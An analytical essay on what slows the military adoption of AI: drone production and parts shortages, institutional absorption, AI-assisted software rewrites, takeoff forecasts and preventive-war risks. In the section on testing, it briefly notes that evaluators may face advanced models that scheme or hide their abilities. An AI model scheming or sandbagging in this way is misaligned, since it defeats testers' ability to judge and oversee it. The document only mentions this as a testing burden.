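Steckler groups what slows military AI into eight barriers, with autonomous drones as his main example. Most of the barriers fit into one of three categories (absorption, hardware or unsolved technology), though he does not divide them this way himself.

| Barrier | Kind of delay | Effect of a total war, in Steckler's view |
|---|---|---|
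| Technical problems | Unsolved technology | More money and talent, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Cultural inertia | Absorption | Persists at first, then gives way |
| Bureaucratic processes | Absorption | Speed up greatly |
| Political obstacles | Absorption | Among the first to fall |
| Industrial challenges | Hardware | Output grows, but missing parts and high wages remain |
| Testing and evaluation | Absorption | Speeds up, but some minimum of safety remains |
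| Integration into units | Absorption | Remains complex however urgent the war |
| Human oversight of missions | Absorption | Some steps speed up, but people still approve the use of force |

Six of the eight barriers are institutional. That count is weak evidence of which delay is longest, because a drone without a motor can't fly even if every office has approved it. Some barriers also fit their category loosely. Integration into units is partly physical, since the catapults that launch medium-sized drones in Ukraine break after about 20 launches, and the US military doesn't yet have a supply system for moving and storing huge numbers of batteries. Oversight slows every mission, even after a unit has fully absorbed its drones.

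Steckler expects a total war against an equal power to remove political obstacles first, because Congress would stop arguing over individual budget lines. He expects bureaucracy to speed up too, as it did after Pearl Harbor, when the government took only weeks to create the War Production Board, which could redirect American industry. But he thinks parts that the country does not know how to make "cannot be willed into existence". The United States had two years to prepare for the Second World War while it supported its allies, yet it still rushed the B-29 into production and lost more B-29s to engine trouble than to enemy fire.

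If he is right, a total war can change which delay binds. Suppose that in peacetime S is 24 months, P is 30 and H is 24. The total is 54 months, and preparation is the binding delay. War cuts S to 3 months and P to 10, but H only to 18. The total falls to 21 months, and hardware becomes the binding delay. I invented these numbers to illustrate how the absorption argument could hold in peacetime and fail soon after a major war began.

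A limited war would do much less to speed up absorption. American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan urgently requested mine-resistant vehicles, but the vehicles took years to arrive, and hundreds of soldiers and marines died as a result. Armored trucks were not a new technology, so most of that delay was probably institutional.

### What a small drone can carry

The premise that industry can build the hardware fails when nobody yet knows how. The clearest example is a small drone that can find and attack targets entirely on its own. It would have to tell a working tank from a wreck, and a soldier from a civilian, using a computer light enough for it to carry.

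Simple object detection works fairly well on a drone's onboard computer, though less well than in the laboratory. Harder judgments need larger models that combine images with reasoning in language, and on that computer these take far longer to produce a result than a battle allows. Hardware also limits navigation without GPS. A drone can compare camera images of the ground with stored ones, but this works poorly when visibility is low or the landscape changes quickly. The best systems combine several kinds of sensors, each of which adds weight and uses power. Drones flying at treetop height also lack an equivalent to the plentiful satellite pictures that high-flying aircraft can match to the ground.

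Training data is also scarce. Steckler compares drones with Waymo's self-driving cars. Waymo has more than 500,000 hours of driving data from the places where its cars operate, and the cars can carry bulky sensors and large batteries, yet they still sometimes need instructions from remote staff. No army has that much data from a battlefield it has not yet fought on, where the enemy will also try to deceive the sensors.

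An army can get around much of this by settling for less autonomy. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a module for $300 that guides a drone to a target its pilot has already selected. Its value is easiest to see in the cost of each hit:

cost per hit = price of a drone ÷ hit rate

If a $700 drone hits 15 percent of the time, each hit costs about $4,700. If the module raises the price to $1,000 and the hit rate to 75 percent, each hit costs about $1,300. The $700 price is an assumption, and the hit rates are rough estimates from Ukraine, but the module would still pay for itself even if the improvement were much smaller.

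Large aircraft have room for better computers and sensors. Steckler thinks capable autonomy is probably close for the YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet that Anduril is developing to fly alongside crewed fighters. He expects the United States to end up with many cheap drones under human control and far fewer large autonomous ones. The premise therefore holds for piloted drones with a guided final approach, and perhaps for uncrewed jets. It does not yet hold for small drones that need no pilot, and neither new factories nor faster approvals would be enough to change that.

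### Hardware time and absorption time for four capabilities

No public source gives both the absorption delay and the hardware delay for any of the main military uses of AI, so the estimates below combine the few known dates with a lot of guesswork.

| Capability | Hardware time | Absorption time | Basis | Likely binding delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General models for staff and logistics | Under 6 months | 2–4 years | Both are guesses, but wide use took about 6 months | Preparation |
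| A new model for targeting, added to Maven | Under 6 months with spare classified computers, 2–4 years without | About 16 months | Absorption from one case, hardware a guess | Preparation, unless computers run short |
| 200,000 cheap attack drones | 2–4 years | 2–5 years | Hardware from targets and parts approval times, absorption a guess | Too close to call |
| Large uncrewed aircraft and ships | 3–8 years | 4–10 years | Both are guesses | Varies by design |

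Language models for staff work need almost no new hardware because people can use them on the computers they already have. Commercial AI tools spread through the Pentagon within months, but much of their use may be shallow. Two Scale AI executives wrote that language models in national security were mostly helping junior staff summarize emails and draft memos, The Washington Times (2026) reported in January. Scale AI wants the military to use more ambitious AI agents, so it has a reason to play down the existing tools.

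Logistics is harder because it depends on good records. In 2024 the manager of Project Linchpin, an Army program to deliver AI models, described the Army's data as scattered and unlabeled. A technology official for the Navy's surface forces said the Navy captured only a tiny share of the data its warships produce. Fixing this may take the Army two years or five, but the delay will not come from manufacturing. The absorption argument therefore holds for staff and logistics work.

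Hardware is harder to rule out as the binding delay for targeting software, because the software needs classified computing. Secret data can't go to the data centers that serve the public, so a headquarters that wants to use a language model on it needs separate, approved machines. Existing machines handled the surge in use of Maven's language models during the air war with Iran, though users might have asked for more if they could have.

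Adding to this capacity is slow. The Pentagon's latest budget request includes $4.2 billion for its own AI infrastructure, but as of August Congress had not approved the money. Steckler notes that building it takes years even with waivers, and that grid power shortages and local opposition have already stalled some civilian data centers. Ukraine's mix of foreign cloud services, domestic data centers and computers near the front is also under strain as its forces use more AI. Classified computing is therefore a hardware limit, but it affects how widely a military can use a model more than how soon it can start. A few headquarters could start on existing machines while the rest of the force waited for new ones.

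### Cheap drones by the hundred thousand

The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program is the best test of the absorption argument because it removes much of the usual paperwork. Alaska Native News' *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* (2026) describes it as a two-year, $1.1 billion effort to buy cheap one-way attack drones. Companies compete in four rounds, called "Gauntlets". Soldiers fly the companies' drones in each round, and the Pentagon places large orders with the winners. The qualifying trials for the second round drew 49 companies with 79 drone models.

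The program's goal is more than 200,000 drones by 2027. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*, reports that the first round, in February and March, led to orders for about 30,000, and that the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 after the second. The drones had also improved quickly. Only 24 percent of those in the first round flew 10 kilometers, while in the second, all 11 models that soldiers tested at long range reached 15.

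Deliveries have lagged far behind orders. *DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II* (Edwards, 2026) reports that by mid-June the Pentagon had accepted a first batch and shipped nearly 2,000 more drones to the services. In August, *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) reported that manufacturers were short of parts. This lag is the strongest evidence against the absorption argument, because officials chose and ordered the drones within months and the factories then could not keep up.

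The orders are small compared with Ukraine's wartime production and use. Ukraine makes hundreds of thousands of drones a month and deploys about 9,000 a day. At that rate, 200,000 drones would last about three weeks. In July the Pentagon official responsible for building up the domestic industry acknowledged that American output was a fraction of Ukraine's and that the effort was still in its earliest and hardest phase, according to Reuters' *Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine's wartime output* (2026).

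The US Army's separate production program, SkyFoundry, aims to make more than 10,000 small drones a month by late 2026 and to acquire at least a million within two to three years, according to S&P Global. Making a million drones would take more than eight years at 10,000 a month, so the Army would have to raise production to roughly three to four times that rate or buy the rest elsewhere.

Large delivery figures can be misleading. In November the Pentagon announced that one office had delivered more than 25,000 drones and counter-drone systems to American forces in the Middle East during the year. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) reports that more than 24,000 were for defending against drones, about 1,300 were one-way attack drones and just over 100 were uncrewed boats and submarines. The attack drones are still a gain,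 since the military had announced its first squadron of them, equipped with the LUCAS, only the previous December, according to Seapower's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026).

#### Motors, batteries and chips

The shortage of parts comes largely from dependence on China. The Next Web, a technology news site, puts China's share at about 90 percent for the permanent magnets in drone motors and about 99 percent for the lithium-ion cells in consumer and commercial drones. The British think tank RUSI (2025) also lists sensors and older types of computer chips as parts for which drone makers depend on China. The United States and its allies lead in the advanced chips that run AI, but a drone also needs many simpler chips for flight control and radio, and Steckler expects China to dominate the world market for those. Some models on the Pentagon's list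 of approved drones contain Chinese motors, batteries or controllers.

China has a hold on magnets because the United States lacks enough plants to process rare-earth metals and turn them into suitable magnets. The quantity that drones need is small. Each small motor contains 5 to 15 grams of magnet, so a four-motor drone needs 20 to 60 grams. A million such drones would need 20 to 60 tonnes, which a few trucks could carry.

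Avoiding Chinese parts is expensive. One manufacturer said that building drones in the United States was "literally 100 times more expensive". The program's budget suggests a much smaller difference. It provides $1.1 billion for 200,000 drones, or at most $5,500 each, while most attritable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. The manufacturer may have been referring to particular components.

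Wages explain only some of the difference. A Ukrainian drone company told Steckler that it paid its average worker $500 a month, while a comparable American earns more than $5,000. Over a 160-hour month, that is about $3 an hour in Ukraine and $31 in the United States. If a drone took ten hours to assemble, American wages would add about $280 to its price.

Ukraine also depends on China. It has moved to assembling drones at home, but the Snake Island Institute found a persistent dependence on imported parts in 2024 and 2025. Years of war have not ended that dependence, which supports Steckler's view that urgency does little to shorten this kind of delay.

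#### Comparing the drones with the people who would use them

At SkyFoundry's target of 10,000 a month, 200,000 drones would take 20 months. Manufacturers say that approving a new component takes 18 to 24 months. If production had to wait for parts from outside China, the total would be 38 to 44 months. The hardware delay is therefore between 20 and 44 months, assuming that SkyFoundry meets its target. Little public information is available to check this estimate. CSET's *The U.S. Aerial Drone Market* finds significant gaps in the data on manufacturing capacity.

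Preparing the force could easily take as long. For decades the United States has had a drone fleet in the single-digit thousands, and its training and career programs fit a fleet of that size. Hundreds of thousands of drones would need many more pilots, mechanics and planners, and new ways to keep friendly drones, helicopters and artillery shells out of one another's way. Air traffic controllers do this today by assigning routes and altitudes, which would not work with thousands of drones at once.

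The shortage of parts is probably the binding delay for the first 30,000 drones, but nobody can say with confidence what the binding delay would be for 200,000. If the Pentagon solved the parts problem, its units might still not be ready.

### Large uncrewed aircraft and ships

The evidence is most limited for large systems. The Navy's MQ-8C helicopter took far longer to test and redesign than to reach its first flight. But a single aircraft is a poor guide to production, and a new design may well take less time.

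Absorption may be fairly easy for uncrewed jets that accompany fighters, because the Air Force plans to buy a small number of them and use them with squadrons it already has. The jets also need no pilots on board, and an air force could store them for years, much like missiles, which reduces one of the largest parts of preparation. Building them could then take longer than learning to use them. Anduril opened a large drone factory in Ohio in March, but it is not yet clear how many aircraft the factory can produce.

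Uncrewed ships are harder on both counts because the Navy has little experience with them. Austin Gray of Blue Water Autonomy, which builds them, asked Steckler what happens when a seagull flies into an engine intake. A crew would clean it out and make repairs, but these ships have none. Gray also said that some motor components have only two or three suppliers in the world. He added that shipbuilders compete for engines with AI data centers, which use the same Caterpillar models in their generators. A boom in civilian AI can therefore slow the construction of military ships that use AI.

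### Shortages that begin with a missing order

A company will not usually build a magnet factory until someone orders magnets. Drone makers will not place that order until they have a contract, and the Pentagon cannot sign one until Congress provides the money. When the drones arrive late, the cause appears to be a shortage of parts, but some of the delay began in an office:

observed wait for hardware = time before anyone orders + time to build

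If the government spends 18 months deciding to order a factory that then takes 24 months to build, the wait is 42 months. Only the 24 months of construction are hardware time, and institutions account for the other 18. According to Steckler, leaders of defense companies complain that Congress relies on temporary budgets, which give them no steady demand to plan around. The 2025 government shutdown also delayed money for existing contracts.

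Batteries show how this happens. From January 1, 2028, the Pentagon may not buy battery materials from China. An opinion article in Stars and Stripes (2026) pointed out that to meet that deadline, a manufacturer that needs 18 to 24 months to approve a new component had to start between January and July 2026. The Defense Production Act allowed the president to move drone parts ahead of other orders and to finance new factories, but the article complained that nobody had used it.

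The government has since begun to address the parts shortage. In August the Pentagon conditionally backed an $820 million expansion of parts production by the drone company PDW, according to TechRadar's *America pours $820 million into homegrown drone parts*. In October the Army opened its own depots to making drone parts, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Opens Depots To Drone Part Production To Fill Massive Demand*. If the government had made these decisions two years earlier, the first 30,000 drones might not have been short of parts.

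Part of the shortage is deliberate, a result of the US ban on Chinese parts. American companies could build drones faster and more cheaply with those parts, as Ukraine does, but the supply could stop in a war with China. RUSI reports that China has tightened its export controls, particularly toward Ukraine, while more drone components flow to Russia. The ban lengthens the delay now in return for a supply the United States could rely on later. That may be sensible, but it works only if the government also pays for alternatives.

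A stockpile would be the cheapest precaution for magnets, since so little material is involved. Before buying one, the Pentagon would need to know which magnets its drones use, but CSIS's *The Drone Supply Chain War* finds that the Pentagon cannot trace its supplies beyond its direct contractors.

Hardware shortages also delay absorption. Instructors can't train pilots on drones that have not arrived, and an army with a few hundred drones can learn only a limited amount about how to use ten thousand. Building and preparation therefore overlap less than the simple formula implies.

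These points only partly support the absorption argument. Institutions may be to blame for a late order, but once it is late, better training and faster approvals cannot make the drones arrive sooner. A government that wanted them sooner would have to spend money on parts, whoever caused the shortage.

### Which capabilities would decide a war

The conclusion that absorption "sets the date" also assumes there is one date. A military might have good targeting software in 2027 but not enough drones until 2030, and which date matters depends on what wins the war. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), from the research organization RAND, approaches this question by dividing warfare into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and attack against defense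 in cyberspace.

For quantity against quality they use Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the First World War:

fighting strength = quality × number²

A force's strength grows with the square of its numbers, because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* gives the example of 300 autonomous fighters that each kill nine opponents for every loss, facing 950 simpler drones. The fighters have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones have 950², or 902,500. The drones win, and by the same law about 300 survive.

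The nine-to-one ratio comes from the Second World War, when Germany's Me 262 jet had roughly that advantage in quality over the American P-51. Three times as many P-51s would have offset it. The RAND team also estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter would. For the same money, the side with robots could buy 4.7 times as many aircraft, which would offset a quality advantage of about 22 to one (4.7²).

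If numbers matter this much, factories matter more than the absorption argument allows. *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, also from RAND (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), suggests that masses of cheap drones could help the United States deter or defeat a major power that has larger forces. But China makes most of the world's drones and their parts, and its officers also know the same law. *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* (McCauley, 2026) summarizes a March article in the Chinese army's newspaper that uses the law to argue for large swarms.

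The square law assumes that every aircraft can reach the enemy and keep shooting, which doesn't describe a one-way drone. If each drone attacks once and nothing stops it, hits equal the number of drones times the hit rate, so doubling the hit rate is as good as doubling the number. Defenses make numbers more valuable again. If the defenders can stop 100 drones, an attack by 150 gets 50 through and an attack by 200 gets 100 through, so a third more drones do twice the damage.

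High quality also has effects that the law leaves out. *Quality Has a Quality All Its Own*, from the Washington think tank CSBA, argues that a superior weapon weakens an enemy even when it does not fire, because the enemy has to spend effort guarding against it. The paper calls this "virtual attrition" and describes the move toward cheap, numerous weapons as a wager. Cheap, short-range drones would also be of little use in the Pacific until something carried them across it.

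The other contests depend less on factories, because an armed force would mainly need to change its plans, training and software. In hiding and finding, the RAND team imagines AI that coordinates decoys, fake radio traffic and troop movements to confuse the enemy. They expect deception to keep working, because even a superintelligent system could not analyze information it did not have. On command, they expect armies to keep letting local units decide how to reach a goal, because those units know things that headquarters does not. In cyberspace, AI could help defenders most by writing software with fewer flaws.

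A country short of drone factories might therefore gain more, and sooner, by absorbing AI for deception and cyber defense than by trying to outbuild China. But it would still need decoys, and physical decoys also come from factories.

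## Whether more capable AI would shorten the delay, and what rivals can infer

Every absorption time given so far comes from a period when people did nearly all the work, including writing the software, assembling the security paperwork, running the trials and teaching the courses. AI systems can already do some of this work, so past absorption times may be a poor guide to future ones. But long delays also include a lot of waiting for votes, signatures and time on test ranges, which more capable AI should shorten far less than the work itself.

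### Large programs rewritten in days

The best evidence comes from software. Bun, a tool for running and packaging JavaScript code, included 535,496 lines in the programming language Zig until 2026. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using AI to translate them into another language, Rust, in 11 days in May. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used an early version of its Claude Fable 5 model. He thinks three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year, which would make the AI about 33 times faster (365 ÷ 11). The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

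Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with the model how to translate each kind of code, then tried the method on three files. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at once. One copy translated each file, and at least two others checked it for mistakes, seeing the changes but not the reasoning behind them. The first full translation took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. Correcting the roughly 1,600 errors that kept it from compiling took another 12 hours. Much of the remaining time went into passing Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks.

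Those tests are the main reason to be careful about applying this result to a military. They existed before the rewrite began, and the agents could run them automatically to check whether the new code worked. An army has no such test of whether a brigade fights better. Even with the tests, the rewrite introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Becoming confident in the program also took much longer than writing it. Anthropic put the new version into its own coding product in June, but the general release was still a preview in early July.

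The code-hosting company GitHub moved more cautiously. It rewrote over 800,000 lines of the software behind its Copilot coding assistant in about 14.5 weeks, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). It kept releasing new versions throughout, split the changes into 128 batches, and used both human review and automated tests. That may be why the project took about nine times as long as Bun's. But Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says nobody could have afforded a rewrite of this size before AI agents. Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, lists similar projects at Shopify, X and Discord.

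Militaries depend on a lot of old software, and connecting new models to it causes part of the delay. Agents that can do a year of code translation in two weeks should shorten that part considerably, if officials allow them on classified networks and someone knows what the old software is supposed to do. They would help less with a project like the Air Force's GPS control system, whose managers were not using the feedback they had.

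### Work that AI could take over

The entries below are judgments about each institutional step, not measurements.

| Step | What AI could do | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Draft it and compare it with existing products | Commanders agreeing on what they need |
| Budget | Prepare and justify the request | The legislature's vote |
| Contract | Compare bids and draft terms | Negotiations and protests by losing companies |
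| Testing | Run simulated trials and pick the most useful live ones | The live trials |
| Security approval | Find flaws and assemble the evidence | An official accepting the risk |
| Training | Tutor individuals and run simulators | Practice as a unit with real equipment |
| Doctrine | Draft manuals and play out war games | Exercises, and officers accepting the result |
| Reorganization | Design new units and plan transfers | Moving people and settling who commands them |

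AI might save the most time in security approval. After the Bun rewrite, an AI tool carried out 11 rounds of security review. The team also set up an automatic tester, which fed the program unusual inputs around the clock and sent the faults it found to Claude to fix. An armed force could produce much of its own security evidence this way. Suppose preparing the evidence takes 12 of the 18 months that new software can wait for an authority to operate. If AI did this in one month, approval would take seven. But if the evidence spends those 12 months waiting for officials to review it, faster preparation would save almost no time.

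Testing is harder to speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to accelerate research most where reasoning or simulation is enough, and least where experiments are slow or expensive. Planning a supply route can be done largely by reasoning or simulation, but finding out whether a drone loses a truck in smoke takes physical experiments. More capable models could even add to the work of testing, because testers will have to deal with advanced models that scheme or hide their abilities, as Dumbacher (2025) notes in *The Path of Most Resistance*.

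A model can draft a doctrine manual in an afternoon, but officers come to understand doctrine partly by writing it. An army that left all the thinking to AI would have its manual sooner but might take just as long to follow it. The 400 German officers who studied the First World War for Seeckt probably learned as much from their arguments as later readers learned from the manual.

### Waiting that AI does not shorten

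MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "asymmetric acceleration" for research speeding up while human institutions do not. One of their examples is the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine. American regulators held a key meeting on it almost a month after the companies announced their trial results, possibly because the rules require at least 15 days' public notice. A defense budget involves the same kind of wait, because the vote could still be eight months away even if AI prepared the request in an hour.

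A legislature can choose to shorten that wait, as Congress did in September 2001 when it approved $40 billion in emergency funding three days after the terrorist attacks. Appropriations and legal authority are slow because lawmakers want time to debate and to check on the executive, and a more capable model does not remove that reason for delay.

Live trials are slow for a statistical reason. If testers want to be 95 percent confident that a serious mistake happens less often than some limit, then

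trials needed without a mistake ≈ 3 ÷ highest acceptable failure rate

To show that a model makes mistakes in no more than 1 percent of trials, testers need about 300 trials in a row without a mistake. At five trials a day per range, that would take 60 days on one range or 15 days on four. A better model is more likely to pass, but testers still need the 300 trials, and a new version may mean starting again. Testers can replace some live trials with simulations only after showing that the simulations match reality.

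Commanders' trust grows in a similar way, as they see a system keep working. Accountability is different because governments may not want to give it to AI at all. If a weapon kills the wrong people, somebody has to answer for it, and no court can punish a model. A government could still let AI make more decisions about using force, but that would be a change of policy that doesn't depend on how fast the model works.

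### The case for rapid dominance

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects AI to become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any person. Billions of copies would then work as scientists and engineers and do decades of military research in a few years. Once they had solved robotics, robot factories would build enormous numbers of the weapons they designed. He thinks a lead of one to three years could be decisive, and that a lead of months might be enough if AI becomes superintelligent quickly.

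His model is the 1991 Gulf War, in which he credits the American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead. The war shows how much a large fielded lead is worth, but it is little evidence of how quickly a country can get one, because American crews had been training on the M1 tank since about 1980 and the F-117 stealth aircraft had been in service since 1983.

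Aschenbrenner's mechanism would avoid some of the absorption that slowed earlier technologies, because robots don't need pilot training and have no careers to protect. Their owners would still have to test them, authorize them and work out how to use them alongside other forces, and would need factories to build them. If he is right, hardware could end up setting the delay. Hacking remains the most plausible shortcut. He acknowledges that unknown frictions could slow things down but thinks a billion superintelligent scientists would overcome enough of them.

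The best-known takeoff dates published since he wrote in 2024 come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) chose 2027 as the most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can, though they thought it would more probably come later. Their scenario went from fully automated coding to superintelligence within the year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, which by itself would put the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. By April, Kokotajlo's middle estimate for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

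The group's November forecast is for much faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that in 2027 a company will probably be better off with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human team and no AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both predictions assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, largely because of AI.

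These forecasts have changed a lot within a year. Their milestones concern research and office work, so anyone using them to date military dominance would have to add Aschenbrenner's mechanism or another like it. The lead also might not last. In the November update, Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training such a system, and perhaps the model itself.

### Why others expect less

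Horowitz told ChinaTalk that there may never be a single moment when AGI arrives. He can imagine thousands of tireless artificial Einsteins improving stealth materials, batteries or the sensors that find submarines, but nobody knows which breakthrough would come first. The government would then have to adopt each one, which he treats as a separate problem from inventing it.

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, explains why intelligence alone might not solve that problem. His essay appears in a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Even if AGI designed a brilliant drone swarm, people would still have to build it and make thousands of small decisions about how units will use it. Those people want different things, and each knows facts that the others don't. Fearon thinks the largest military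 gains may go to the country that best reorganizes its defense industry, and that a country's ability to do this depends more on its government and society than on its AI.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They expect AI to spread over decades because people and organizations change slowly, and to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. The Pentagon has quickly adopted AI for office tasks such as drafting memos, which are not dangerous, so their argument fits weapons and targeting better than office work.

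In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Alex Weisiger (2025) of the University of Pennsylvania doubts that being first would bring large gains, even after a military had fully adopted AGI. Weisiger points out that enemies avoid being predictable, so even a perfect strategist would often lose. Germany's attack on France in 1940 could have ended in the encirclement of the German army if Allied generals had reacted sooner. AGI might have found the best available gamble, but it could still have failed. Defenders also hide, spread out and copy or counter whatever is hurting them. Losses at the front would be so high that the leading military's supply of replacements would limit its advantage. Victory also would not make the defeated population accept its new rulers, as the United States learned in Afghanistan and Iraq.

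Weisiger does expect AGI to widen the gap between advanced and backward militaries. His argument works well against the idea that a cleverer general wins easily, but it is less convincing against Aschenbrenner, who expects new kinds of weapons to arrive faster than anyone can respond. Which of them is right depends on whether the leader can field new weapons faster than its rival can field countermeasures. A rival seven months behind would also have AI to help design countermeasures, and some, such as nets and decoys, are cheap. If the leader absorbs AI slowly, the rival has more time to put these countermeasures in place.

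### Fitting absorption into a takeoff

Suppose a takeoff lasts 12 months, as in the *AI 2027* scenario, while absorption takes 48. For a new ability to produce a fielded lead before the takeoff ends, the military has to absorb it in whatever time remains:

speed-up needed = normal absorption time ÷ time left in the takeoff

| When the ability appears | 12-month takeoff | 10-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|
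| At the start | 4 times faster | None needed |
| Halfway through | 8 times faster | None needed |
| Three-quarters through | 16 times faster | 1.6 times faster |

The most powerful abilities would presumably appear last, when there is least time to absorb them. Whether AI could manage even the fourfold speed-up depends on how much of the 48 months is waiting:

new absorption time = work ÷ speed-up + waiting

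If, hypothetically, 30 months of the delay are work and 18 are waiting, AI that did the work ten times faster would cut the total from 48 months to 21 (30 ÷ 10 + 18). Even instant work would leave 18 months. To reach 12, the government would also have to halve the waiting to nine months. Whatever the actual split, if waiting takes more than 12 months, politicians and officials would have to shorten it to reach that total. If the capability took 18 months to build, it would arrive after the takeoff ended even with no absorption delay, unless AI also sped up the factories.

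In a 10-year takeoff, AI would be more like earlier technologies. An army could complete two full cycles of absorption, learning from the first before starting the second, and rivals would have time to copy the army. A seven-month civilian lead covers 58 percent of a 12-month takeoff but only 6 percent of a 10-year one, so the same lead could mean a far larger difference in ability if the takeoff is fast.

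Faster absorption also makes the civilian lead matter more. In the earlier example, the leader needed 48 months and its rival 36, so a seven-month civilian lead left the leader five months behind in the field. If AI made both militaries four times faster, they would need 12 and nine months, and the leader would be four months ahead (7 + 9 − 12). They would be level if both became about 1.7 times faster. But if only the rival became four times faster, the leader would be 32 months behind (7 + 9 − 48). The leader therefore gains from AI that speeds up absorption only if its own institutions use it too.

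### What a rival can see

A country falling behind in AI has to guess how soon its rival's lead will become a military threat. A long absorption delay gives it time to catch up or prepare a defense. That time gives its leaders less reason to do anything desperate, but only if they believe the delay is real and will last.

Rivals can be more confident about hardware delays than institutional ones. Satellites can photograph a shipyard, and a factory can take two years to build. Institutional delays come from rules, habits and missing skills, which are hard to see from abroad, and parts of them can end suddenly. Ukraine cut the approval time for new drones to as little as two weeks, and the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board can already waive rules that are not set in law.

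As an invented example, suppose a rival faces two threats, each most likely 24 months away. Hardware delays the first, and the estimate could be wrong by three months either way. Institutions delay the second, and there is a 20 percent chance that a decree or a crisis will cut that delay to four months. On average, the second threat is only slightly closer, at 20 months (0.8 × 24 + 0.2 × 4). But a cautious general staff plans for the bad case, which is 21 months away for the first threat and four for the second. An institutional delay may therefore reassure a rival less than a hardware delay of the same length.

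The contrast is less sharp in practice. A drone factory can look like any other factory, and Miles Brundage, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, doubts that outside signs can show whether a data center is doing civilian or military work. Open governments also publish a good deal about their institutional delays. A Chinese analyst can read in a GAO report how long American weapons programs take, but an American analyst has no equivalent for the Chinese army. American delays therefore probably reassure China more than Chinese delays reassure the United States.

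A decree also removes only some of the delay. It can cancel a review overnight, but training 10,000 drone operators still takes time and requires courses and large exercises, which a rival might notice.

### Whether a rival would strike first

A preventive attack is an attack meant to stop another country from becoming stronger later. For a leader who weighs the costs and benefits, it makes sense only if

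chance that the lead would be decisive × chance that the attack stops it × loss avoided > cost of the war

Neither chance can exceed 100 percent, so the attack never makes sense if the war would do as much harm as the loss it is meant to avoid. If both chances are 50 percent, the war has to do less than a quarter as much harm as that loss.

Horowitz told ChinaTalk that the case for attacking to stop AGI rests on three assumptions, all of which he doubts. One is that AGI is a finish line that brings an immediate jump in power. Slow absorption makes such a jump less likely, though hacking is again the main exception. Slow absorption also means that American forces would spend the next few years fielding models that already exist, and bombing data centers would not take those models away.

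The attacker also has to believe that it would gain nothing by coming second. Karl Mueller, who also wrote for Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first because it expects to use the technology better. American institutional delays would make that plan more attractive, but a 12-month takeoff would make it riskier, since a follower could be far behind before it had copied anything.

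Horowitz's remaining assumption is that the attacker can see what to hit and when. An institutional delay makes this harder, because a missile can't destroy a backlog of approvals the way it can destroy a factory, and outsiders can't tell when their last useful chance to attack has come. Experts disagree about whether this uncertainty is dangerous. Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of ambiguity before AGI is the main danger because it leads to miscalculation, and that reaching AGI quickly and openly might be safer. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection, think uncertainty about the size and duration of a lead discourages drastic action. Both views seem plausible, since an unsure government can wait for more information in quiet times but may not dare to in a crisis.

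Mueller thinks leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more than what it can do. In 2025 he did not expect AGI before the 2030s, which is later than the AI Futures Project now forecasts, and he expected militaries to need more than a few years to integrate it. That delay won't reassure a rival that doesn't expect it, so he advises a leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential. By that reasoning, the Pentagon's 30-day target for new models is risky because it could alarm China even if nobody meets it.

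Mueller adds that the leading country might also attack, to keep its advantage. Slow institutions could make this more tempting, because a government that expects to lose its civilian lead before its forces can use it may prefer to damage its rival's laboratories while still ahead.

Nuclear weapons are the strongest reason to expect restraint. Fearon argues that AGI would not let one country safely disarm another that had hidden and protected its nuclear forces. Thousands of steps would have to go right the first time, and nobody could test the whole plan. If the outcomes are independent,

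chance of destroying every weapon = (chance of destroying one)^(number of weapons)

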